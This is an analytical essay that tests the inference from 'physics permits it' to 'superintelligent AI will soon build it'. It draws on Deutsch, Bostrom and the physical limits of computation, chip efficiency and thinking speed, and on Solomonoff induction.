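# How far intelligence, time and resources can extend technology within the laws of physics

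## From what physics allows to what gets built

Physicists, engineers, economists and philosophers have written about how fast a computer could run, how long medicine could keep a person alive and how far ahead a forecaster could see if the laws of nature were the only obstacle. These limits matter for forecasts about artificial intelligence because many researchers take seriously the prospect of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans, and groups of humans, at almost every intellectual task. Such an AI could do research, and people who expect it tend to expect it to lead to treatments for ageing, machines that build with single atoms, industry in space and a century of progress in a decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, writes of the "near magical technological powers" that superintelligence could unlock.

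Most of these forecasts rest on the inference that if physics permits a technology, then enough intelligence, time and resources will produce it, perhaps soon. This inference has some support, since people have often called a thing impossible shortly before somebody did it. But many obstacles can keep a physically possible technology from existing by a given date, such as 2040, and they differ from one technology to the next.

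### The inference in four premises

Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. The technology violates no known law of physics.
2. Whatever the laws of physics permit, someone with the right knowledge can build.
3. Enough intelligence, time and resources will supply that knowledge.
4. Advanced AI will soon supply the intelligence, the time and the resources.

Therefore the technology will soon exist.

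This four-step argument is a reconstruction. Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch contributed most to the middle of it, but neither set it out in these steps or attached dates to it. Numbering the premises is useful because people often establish one and then talk as if they had established all of them. For example, someone who checks that a fusion rocket breaks no conservation law has shown only premise 1.

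Premise 3 is the hardest to pin down because it sets no limit on "enough". This makes it nearly true by definition, since any project that failed can be said not to have had enough. Premise 4 then needs a definite amount and a date. An argument that leaves the amount open in premise 3 but treats it as known in premise 4 omits the hard part, which is working out how much is enough.

### Deutsch: forbidden or achievable

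The best-known defence of premise 2 comes from Deutsch (2012), who proposed in *Constructor Theory* to rewrite physics as an account of which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A constructor is anything that causes a transformation and keeps its ability to cause it again, such as a catalyst, a living cell or a car factory. Deutsch counts a transformation as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or on how well the constructor could keep its ability to do so. He counts every other transformation as impossible, which leaves no middle category of transformations that the laws allow but nobody could ever perform.

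In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a book for general readers, Deutsch argues that every transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. in/congruent's *Travelling at the speed of light* (2023) reproduces the passage. Suppose the laws allowed some transformation, yet no technology could ever achieve it, whatever anyone knew. That failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or would follow from one. But then the laws would forbid the transformation, contradicting the assumption that they allowed it.

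How much this proves depends on what counts as an obstacle. Deutsch sets aside "parochial" obstacles, by which he means that people lack the knowledge or the wealth. He also allows that some possible transformations may, by chance, never happen. A critic can question the step from "permanent failure" to "law". A failure might be permanent because of several separate circumstances, such as the distance to a rare material, the cost of fetching it and the short life of the civilisation that wanted it, without any law forbidding success. Deutsch can class all of these as parochial or accidental, which saves the argument but narrows what it establishes.

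Deutsch made the narrowness explicit in later work. Deutsch and Marletto (2025) state in *Constructor theory of time* that "possible" does not mean that a thing happens sometimes, or at all, and that the description of a task leaves out how long a constructor would take to perform it. The passage from the book goes further by also applying the dichotomy to a transformation "to be performed in a given time with given resources". On that reading, "cure Alzheimer's disease by 2035 with the laboratories that now exist" is itself a transformation, and is either forbidden or achievable. The dichotomy still can't settle questions about dates, because nobody can tell from the known laws which tasks with deadlines are achievable.

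A blunter objection is that Deutsch's claim is a tautology, because it only means that people can solve a problem if they know how to solve it. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises this objection and answers that Deutsch is denying that anything except natural law stands permanently in the way. That is a substantial claim, and the answer seems right. Still, it leaves open how much time and effort "the right knowledge" would take to acquire, and whether anyone will find it.

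### Bostrom: the completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease. He called this the technological completion conjecture. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a looser version that covers all capabilities the laws of physics allow. Bostrom's wording is more careful, since crossing an ocean in a day might count as an important basic capability, but a particular airship design would not.

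The reasoning is that neglected technologies become easier to develop even when nobody is working on them. Instruments improve and general understanding grows, until an indirect route opens up or a tiny effort along the direct one is enough. Bostrom compares the space of obtainable capabilities to a large box of finite volume, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where people pour the sand determines which piles rise first, but the box eventually fills if they keep pouring.

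The picture is a good one, but it assumes that the box has no sealed compartments, which would stay empty however long one poured. Bostrom recognized this and named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with physical law but too difficult to develop even with indefinitely long effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues. The first possibility shows how Bostrom's claim differs from Deutsch's. Deutsch's argument concerns what somebody could accomplish with the right knowledge, so one can accept all of it and still doubt that any search would find that knowledge. Premise 2 can therefore be true of a technology even if premise 3 is false.

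Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for the state in which a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities that physics permits. *Deep Utopia* is largely about life in that state, in which, he writes, human nature itself becomes "entirely malleable". Much of the writing on superintelligence describes technological maturity without saying how long it would take to reach. The conjecture doesn't give a timescale either, and it would be true even if the last important capability arrived in the year 12,000.

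In a shorter essay, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom asks people who doubt radical technologies whether they doubt that these will ever be feasible or only doubt the timescale. He asks whether they would still be doubtful given fifty years, two hundred or ten thousand. Much scepticism is careless about this distinction. Enthusiasts make the same mistake when they argue that a technology is feasible within ten thousand years and then predict it for the 2030s.

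### Possible, reachable, affordable, on time

"We could build that" can mean several different things. A technology is **physically possible** if it violates no law of physics, whether or not anyone could build it. It is **reachable** if some sequence of feasible steps leads to it from the present state of the world. It is **affordable** if somebody is able and willing to supply the money, materials and labour for those steps. A technology that meets all three conditions may still not arrive **by a given date**.

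Growing a hundred-year-old oak from an acorn in one's own garden is physically possible, people know how to do it, and the acorn is free. Yet a person who plants the acorn today will not have the oak by next summer, and a thousand gardeners would do no better than one. Deutsch could fairly reply that the wait reflects the limits of what gardeners know, and that someone with far better biology might grow or assemble the tree faster. That may be right, but it doesn't help a person who has promised the oak for next summer.

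One of Deutsch's own examples fails on cost instead. Turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a mass *M* of gold takes at least (*M* − *m*)*c*² of energy, where *c* is the speed of light. That minimum is zero for someone who starts with the same mass of hydrogen as the gold they want, so conservation of energy doesn't rule it out. But Deutsch presumes that no real device could come close to the limit, and the near-optimal machine he sketches relies on a particle accelerator, with a fusion reactor to power it when energy is short, so mining gold is cheaper.

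People skip judging reachability most often, perhaps because it takes the most work. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, but adds that the urn must be "highly tubular" because some technologies have to come out before others. No society is likely to have both jet planes and flint axes. A jet engine needs alloys, which need furnaces, which need fuel and people who can measure temperature. Knowing the finished design would shorten this sequence a great deal but wouldn't eliminate it.

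### What intelligence, time and resources each buy

"Intelligence" in premise 3 can mean better minds, faster minds or more of them. The forum essay *What are the limits of superintelligence?* suggests that a simulated human mind running at 64 times normal speed might count as a superintelligence, and so might 65,535 slightly slower ones working in parallel. The three have different advantages. A better mind may see a method that any number of ordinary ones would miss. A faster mind finishes a long chain of reasoning sooner. Many minds can try many approaches at once but may not finish any single one earlier.

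AI could offer all three. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that more computing can speed up a sequence of steps or run more steps at once, and that operators can copy a digital mind and everything it has learned. By the study's standard, a superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should do it perhaps ten times faster.

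Extra workers can speed up work that can be divided among them, but not a series of steps that must each wait for the result of the one before. In his shorter essay, Bostrom imagines an upload, a human mind copied into software, that lives through a subjective year in one hour. If the upload worked on a problem that needed ten thirty-day experiments in a row, it would have 720 subjective years to think during each experiment, but the ten experiments would still take 300 days. The upload may well use that time to find a way to manage with three experiments, or with quicker ones, and much of the hope for fast AI-driven research rests on that kind of saving. How many steps thinking can remove has to be worked out case by case.

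Resources include matter, energy, computing power and instruments. The history of the atomic bomb shows how long it can take to gather them after someone has the idea. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* recounts how, on 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert, had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same morning. But a bomb also needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and the United States had to build an industry to get them. The first bomb did not explode until 1945. Fissile material was the bottleneck, the input that limits the whole process when the others are plentiful. More scientists like Szilard would have helped design the plants, but the plants would still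 have had to be built.

Deutsch answers worries about resources by defining wealth as the set of transformations an entity could perform without creating new knowledge, and he argues that wealth has always consisted fundamentally of knowledge. On his account, ore and sunlight are only raw material for someone who knows how to use them, and wealth will consist almost entirely of knowledge once people have a universal constructor, a programmable machine able to perform every task that any programmable machine could. This is plausible as a description of technological maturity. For the period before then, *What are the limits of superintelligence?* is more useful because it points out that somebody has to fabricate computing hardware and plug it in before any mind can run on it. Some things also stay scarce, and The Economist argues in *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* that physical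 resources, above all land, would limit even an economic explosion driven by superintelligence.

### Ceilings, headroom and existence proofs

More intelligence helps only where performance can still improve. The ceiling of a task is the best performance any intelligence could reach, and the headroom is the gap between present performance and that ceiling. In noughts and crosses, a careful child already plays perfectly, so there is no headroom, and a superintelligence could only draw against that child. Other tasks may have enormous headroom. Physics sets some ceilings, including those for computers, and others come from mathematics or the available data.

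Genewein and colleagues describe an upper limit on intelligence, which they call universal AI. It is an idealised agent that by definition achieves the highest possible average score over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run this agent exactly, so real systems can only approach its performance. Even this agent can learn only so much from a given amount of data. The researchers conclude that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they do not promise that it could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots.

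Often the best evidence that a technology can be improved is an existence proof, something already in the world that shows the capability is possible. Birds showed people that heavy objects could fly long before anyone understood lift. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* argues that since evolution, a blind process, turned apes into humans, it must be possible to improve intelligence, and a process that aims to improve it should do so more efficiently. The essay rightly calls this a weak argument. Evolution took a very long time, and an existence proof leaves much unknown. Birds did not show that an aircraft could carry four hundred people, as some now do, or how to build one.

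### Three objections to premise 2

Premise 2 is the step from what the laws of physics permit to what someone could build. Critics can attack it at several points, and some of the replies are stronger than others.

Known physics may be incomplete, so a design that breaks no known law could still break an unknown one. Deutsch replies that if true principles of constructor theory implied that a task was possible, no law could prevent it, not even an undiscovered one. But nobody has such principles in a form that could establish that a fusion reactor is possible. Deutsch concedes that the principles he proposed may be false, and he says that current physics can show that a task is impossible but cannot show that one is possible until somebody has designed a constructor for it. He adds that disputes over quantum computers, controlled fusion, immortality and molecular assemblers had, up to 2012,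 depended more on the participants' intuitions than on science.

Pessimists have also been wrong because they lacked key facts. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote of the stars that "we can never know anything of their chemical or mineralogical structure". About twenty-five years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the sun from lines in its light. In a chapter excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used Comte as an example of an expert who reasoned correctly from the available facts while the vital ones were still undiscovered. Surprises from new physics look like a minor concern in either direction for most technologies in AI forecasts, because these use ordinary atoms at ordinary energies, where physicists have tested the laws heavily.

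A more serious objection is that the laws of physics might allow a machine to exist and to go on existing even though there is no way to make it from anything now available. It might need conditions that only the early universe provided, for example. Deutsch deals with this case by definition. He counts a task as impossible if the machine that performs it could not be built from naturally occurring resources. He calls the version of a task that includes all the preliminaries "pharaonic", after the pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks.

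The definition preserves the dichotomy but breaks the link between premises 1 and 2, which is a serious drawback. Premise 1 is only that the finished technology violates no known law. An engineer can check that on paper, as people do in exploratory engineering, where they use established physics to design devices that nobody can yet build. If "possible" now includes a path from natural materials, then checking the finished design no longer shows that the technology is possible. Someone must also find the path, or at least give a reason to believe one exists. The word "possible" therefore has two senses in forecasts that move from "no law forbids it" to "it is possible" to "we can get it".

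Finally, a technology may never be built because nobody wants it. Deutsch readily accepts this, writing that the story of almost any transformation is a story about people, who must create the knowledge and then choose to apply it. Moral knowledge is therefore a significant part of the explanation. Bostrom replies, again using the sand analogy, that once a technology becomes easy enough, even slight interest will produce it. That is fairly convincing for a capability that a hobbyist could develop, but much less so for one that needs a continent's worth of equipment. Bostrom also notes that obtaining a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all. Even if every technology arrives eventually, the order and timing remain open. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* emphasises this because a defence that comes after the weapon may come too late.

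### Why "soon", and which case tests what

The case for premise 4, that AI will soon supply the inputs, rests on growth rates. Genewein and colleagues multiply three of them: each year, computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing that a given result requires by a factor of about three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective computing, meaning computing adjusted for better algorithms, by ten billion. For each copy of an AI that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive.

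Those figures are startling, and the trend need not last the full decade to matter. But they measure only computing. Genewein and colleagues say that capabilities might grow in proportion to computing or far more slowly, and that progress in many fields requires ever more research effort, so some forces speed progress up while others slow it down. A tenfold increase in computing also does not bring ten times as many telescopes, hospital patients or tonnes of steel. AI might multiply some of those too, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

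Each of the eight cases bears on more than one premise. The table lists the premise that each tests hardest.

| Case | Premise | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1: no known law forbids it | How much headroom physical law leaves above present machines |
| Discovery of physical laws | 3: the inputs supply the knowledge | Whether thought can replace observations and instruments |
| Weather forecasting | 3: the inputs supply the knowledge | Whether a ceiling on prediction holds for every forecaster, however intelligent |
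| Hard computations | 2: the right knowledge is enough | Whether a fast enough method exists for anyone to know |
| Molecular manufacturing | 2: the right knowledge is enough | Whether a path leads from present tools to the machines on paper |
| Medicine | 3: the inputs supply the knowledge | How many slow serial steps in living bodies thought can remove |
| Self-expanding industry | 4: AI soon supplies the inputs | How fast machines can multiply matter and energy in useful form |
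| A century of progress in a decade | 4: AI soon supplies the inputs | Whether all the inputs can grow quickly enough together |

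## Computers and engines measured against physical limits

Computers make a good first test of premise 1 because physicists have calculated limits that apply to any computer, even one designed by a superintelligence. These limits concern how much heat a computer gives off, how fast it can run, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can communicate.

### Four limits on any computer

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. Resetting a bit to 0, whatever it was before, releases at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit exists because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. The bit ends up as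 0 whether it started as 0 or 1, so the difference must be preserved somewhere else. It passes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. An operation that destroys no information has no such minimum.

Energy also limits speed. To take a step, a computer has to move into a physical state that can be told apart from the one before. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* to do this, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant. It can therefore take at most 2*E*/π*ħ* steps a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit of *c*²/*h*, where *h* is 2π*ħ*. This is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, a quarter of the Margolus-Levitin figure for the same mass. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* reports that critics faulted Bremermann for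 misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time, so the later theorem is safer to use. Lloyd adds that dividing the energy among many processors leaves the total number of steps unchanged, because each processor then runs more slowly.

The third limit is on memory. Jacob Bekenstein showed that a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, that is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, so ordinary devices will always fall far short of it.

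Finally, no signal can travel faster than light. At the clock rate of the H100, an AI chip made by NVIDIA, light travels only 16 centimetres per tick, as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu noted in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). (CMOS is the standard technology for silicon chips.) Parts of a machine that are further apart than this cannot exchange results on every tick. A large computer must therefore do most of its work in many places at once, which does not speed up steps that have to be done one after another.

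### The one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd applied these limits to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd estimated its memory by treating the contents as hot radiation and got about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below Bekenstein's bound. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, or billions of times while light crosses the case.

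Nobody could build this machine, and Lloyd gives most of the reasons himself. An ordinary computer leaves nearly all its energy in the mass of its atoms. The ultimate laptop would have to release all of that energy, so its memory would be a plasma at about 590 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Its builders would have to confine the plasma to one litre and control it so that it ran a program.

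Using the laptop would be no easier. Every real computer makes errors and has to get rid of them as heat. By Lloyd's estimate, the laptop could shed its errors through its surface only if it made fewer than one per ten billion operations, and even then it would radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. It would have to take in energy equivalent to its whole mass several times per nanosecond. Reading the results would also be a problem, since even a much smaller machine with 10²³ bits of memory would take thousands of years to read out once at a trillion bits a second.

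Lloyd's more conservative version leaves the atoms intact and stores one bit on each nucleus. With about 10²⁵ nuclei, each flipping 10¹⁵ times a second, it would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is 10¹⁰ times fewer than the ultimate laptop and about 10²⁵ times more than an H100, although flipping a bit is a much simpler operation than the multiplications an H100 does. Nobody knows how to build this machine either, but early quantum computers did store bits on single nuclei and flip them as fast as the energy involved allowed, which was slow because that energy was tiny.

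Limits of this kind are most useful for ruling things out. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits in its whole history. Even a computer made of the whole universe could therefore not have finished a method that needs 10¹³⁰ steps, and solving the problem would require a method with fewer steps, if one exists.

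### The headroom of a 2026 chip

Energy per arithmetic operation is a more practical measure for AI, since data centres must buy power and remove heat. NVIDIA specifies that a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, its leading AI processors of 2026, performs 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second when training in 4-bit arithmetic. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation for the whole site. The company quotes a higher rate for running finished models, but Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on supercomputing hardware, assumes that rate relies on sparsity, which skips multiplications by zero.

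Less than a tenth of a trillionth of a joule per operation is still about 25 million times the energy needed to erase one bit at Landauer's limit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. Ho and colleagues started from a circuit of about 300 transistors that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time. After allowing for the control circuits that any practical chip needs, they estimated 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. If each switch erases one bit, the room for improvement shrinks to a factor of between about 8,000 and 800,000.

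| Energy for one 4-bit operation | Joules | Headroom of a Rubin site |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin site, 2026 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | – |
| Best that silicon chips will do, central estimate by Ho and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 340 times |
| 3,000 erasures at Landauer's limit | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 8,000 times |
| 30 erasures at Landauer's limit | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 800,000 times |
| One erasure at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | about 25 million times |

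### Where silicon stops

The second row of the table lies far above Landauer's limit for two reasons. A transistor that switched at the minimum energy would flip at random from heat alone, so a reliable one needs ten to a few hundred times more. Chips also spend energy charging the wires between transistors. This energy grows with the wire's length and with the square of the voltage, and the electrical capacity of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed since 2007. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range, drew values at random and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. (They put Landauer's limit at 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which leaves out the factor ln 2, but the other uncertainties swamp the difference.)

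That ceiling is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, give or take a factor of five. The most pessimistic values for the wires would put it close to what a Rubin site already achieves. The gain in efficiency since the H100 depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A Rubin site performs 1.6 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100 chip alone, which is a small gain even allowing for the site's overheads. The site performs nearly nine times as many operations per joule at 4 bits as at 16. Lowering precision has been an easy way to gain efficiency, but going from four bits to one allows only two more halvings.

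Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI (2024). At that pace, chips would reach a 200-fold ceiling in about sixteen years, near the end of the 2030s. Efficiency would grow about 29-fold in one decade, which is below the ceiling, and about 840-fold in two, which is probably above it. The ceiling therefore does little to undermine the ten-year extrapolation by Genewein and colleagues, especially since most of the growth they project comes from spending and better algorithms.

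Manufacturing alone is advancing more slowly. In June 2026 IBM announced a "sub-1 nanometre" process that fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports almost twice the density of IBM's 2021 chip and up to 70 per cent better energy efficiency, and says products could arrive in about five years. A 70 per cent gain over the five years between the two chips is about 11 per cent a year. Process names are also a poor guide to how much room remains, since a "3 nanometre" chip has transistor gates about 48 nanometres apart.

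Even if chips reached a limit on energy efficiency, cheaper manufacturing could keep lowering the price of computing for a long time before electricity costs stopped it from falling further. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 GPU cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years.

### Computers that erase nothing

All these estimates for silicon assume that chips throw away the energy they use at each switch, an assumption that reversible computing drops. An ordinary AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate passes two inputs through unchanged and flips a third if both are 1, so its outputs determine its inputs.

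Landauer thought a computer that never erased anything would be impractical because its memory would fill with records. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), his colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. The machine runs a calculation, stores the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which clears the records without erasing them. No known law sets a minimum energy for a computation done this way.

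In an ordinary chip, the voltage jumps abruptly and the energy becomes heat. A reversible chip raises and lowers its voltages gradually, so most of the energy can flow back to the power supply. The more slowly it runs, the less energy it loses. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing such circuits, halving the energy per operation roughly doubles the time each operation takes. The circuits also need extra wiring and extra steps to undo their intermediate results.

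Vaire Computing, a London company, tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. It used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, and was the first to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that changes voltage gradually. Clarke had earlier reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that simulations pointed to a 50 per cent saving, and that the company had kept the logic simple, using little more than adders and shift registers. The 30 per cent saving is about as much as conventional AI chips gain in energy efficiency in a year.

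In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made reversible test chips. Many of the chips worked, but none led to anything large enough to sell. He compares the repeated funding of the same milestone to an infinite loop. He blames the lack of progress on the inductor, which has to store the chip's energy and return it on every cycle, billions of times a second. Superconducting inductors might do this for the small, cold chips that control quantum computers, which would need only a single layer of special material. An AI processor such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers. Vaire states a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible in fifteen years, but present evidence falls far short of supporting that.

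Single bits have come much closer to the limit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied a tiny whirl of current in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin, which can sit in either of two neighbouring spots that serve as 0 and 1. They pushed it back and forth with an alternating current and measured work per cycle as low as four times *kT* ln 2. This cycle did not erase the bit, but they estimated from simulations that the work needed to erase it is within a factor of ten of the limit.

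Cooling the bit to 4.2 kelvin lowers Landauer's limit about seventyfold, but the refrigerator also uses energy. A perfect one needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature, which brings the minimum back to the room-temperature figure, and real refrigerators need much more. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, warned that refrigeration considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips.

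### Machines that are nearly finished

Some technologies have little room to improve on the measure people care about most. A large electric motor turns more than 95 per cent of its electricity into motion, so even the best possible design could add only a few percentage points of efficiency. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a message from London to New York takes about 27 milliseconds. No technology could send it along the Earth's surface in less than about 19 milliseconds. A superintelligence could still improve other measures, such as by making the motor lighter or cheaper or sending more data down the fibre.

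The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, suggests that humanity may be close to several "end-state technologies", which nobody can improve much further. He argues that agents with goals keep looking for more efficient ways to achieve them, and that technology has advanced this way without any overall plan. Undiscovered physics may allow further improvement, but he expects civilisations to exhaust that too eventually.

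This is plausible as a claim about where technology is heading, but Vinding's example of how close we are to the limits is weaker. Citing Lloyd, he says that computing could reach its end state within perhaps 250 years if current growth continues. Lloyd did calculate that Moore's law, the doubling of computer performance every two years, would close the gap to the ultimate laptop in 250 years, but he called such an extrapolation "highly unlikely". The ultimate laptop would also outshine the Sun. Motors and optical fibre support Vinding's point better than computers do.

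Physical limits are of little help in predicting when a technology will improve, as heat engines show. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the largest share of its heat that any engine could turn into work. In modern terms, that share is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*c and *T*h are the absolute temperatures of the engine's cold and hot sides. No engine can therefore turn all its heat into work while its cold side is above absolute zero. The engines of Carnot's day converted a few per cent of their heat, and the best gas-fired power stations now convert more than 60 per cent. His formula would be just as true if engineers had stopped at 10 per cent.

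### How fast could a mind run?

Thinking speed seems to have far more room to grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning against building superintelligence. In its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they claim that physics permits geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than people, "if not millions or billions". Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a chip needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, it would still be 10,000 times faster.

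The argument concerns only serial steps. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not estimating how many transistors a simulated neuron would need, and they grant that nobody agrees on the number needed to compute whether a neuron fires. They would be surprised if that computation took well over a thousand switches in a row, since brains do most of their work in parallel. That seems reasonable, but the argument does not account for heat or wiring.

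Suppose, for a rough calculation, that thinking at human speed takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common guess that could be wrong by several powers of ten. Suppose also that signals must cross the machine within the time one neuron takes to fire, which is ten milliseconds at human speed and proportionally less in a faster mind.

| Speed compared with a human | Greatest width of the machine | Power at a Rubin site's efficiency | Power at the central silicon ceiling |
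|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 300 metres | 0.7 megawatts | 2 kilowatts |
| 1 million times | 3 metres | 70 megawatts | 200 kilowatts |
| 1 billion times | 3 millimetres | 70 gigawatts | 200 megawatts |

On these assumptions, a mind 10,000 times faster than a person is well within the limits and could run on a small part of an existing data centre. A mind a million times faster looks possible with hardware near the limits of silicon. A mind a billion times faster would require removing heat equal to the output of a small power station from something the size of a peppercorn. It would therefore need either reversible hardware, which is slow, or a way of thinking that takes far fewer operations than the brain appears to use.

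Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a strong case for the lower end of their range. They also stress that the hardware of 2025 was already fast enough to reach it. A designer would still need the right computation to run on that hardware, and they assume somebody will find it.

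## Working out laws of nature from very little data

A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would have 27 subjective years to think about each day's observations. If it could work out the laws of nature from a handful of observations, it could skip most of the instruments and experiments that scientists have needed, and premise 3 would be much more likely to be true.

Yudkowsky made the boldest claim of this kind in 2008, in an aside explaining the moral of his short story *That Alien Message*. He wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He added that it might need only one frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bent.

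In the story, stars flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, one bit per second, in a world where potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common than in ours. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. After ten years of work, they have two main theories. One treats the bits as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other as a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule. Then a second message arrives, and its first 128 bits favour the five-dimensional theory. After a few more messages, people can predict nearly everything the stars will send. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used sensory data with extreme inefficiency.

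The story is an illustration and not evidence, because a story can stipulate that its characters succeed. Its planet full of Einsteins also could not choose between two theories in ten years of thinking, but did so almost at once after receiving 128 new bits, which is less helpful to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky hedged the webcam claim by adding that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", only one under direct consideration. This weaker reading is plausible. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, and a mind that explored simple mathematical structures might well write down Einstein's equations. But then the frames of the apple contribute hardly anything, because the same mind could have written the equations without seeing any frames. The stronger reading, that the frames make the theory likely, matters more for forecasts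 because nobody can build much on a theory that is one of a billion candidates.

### The best possible learner

Yudkowsky accepts that we can learn only so much from finite data. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. He argues that people wrongly assume the limit lies near what they are used to. His standard for the limit is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s.

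The method starts with every computer program that could have produced the data. A program *n* bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The learner discards every program whose output conflicts with the observations and predicts the next observation by a weighted vote of the rest. A law of nature is considered as part of a program that generates what the camera records. If one theory's program is 100 bits longer than another's, its starting weight is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and the data must favour it by that factor before the two weights are equal. If both programs fit equally well, the shorter one keeps its greater weight however many frames arrive.

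AIXI, the agent behind the "universal AI" described earlier, uses the same weights to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. It runs experiments when the knowledge gained is likely to increase that reward. Genewein and colleagues note that Solomonoff induction makes the fewest prediction errors on average over all computable worlds, and AIXI's top score is the same kind of average. Another agent may do better in a particular world.

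No computer can carry out either method. The learner would have to know which programs will eventually produce another output and which will run forever without one, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this. Limiting each program's running time removes this obstacle, but there are still too many programs to try. There are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ programs exactly 400 bits long (the length of fifty characters of text), more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimates the universe can have performed in its history. A real superintelligence would therefore need ways to find good hypotheses without listing them all, and nobody knows how close to the ideal it could come.

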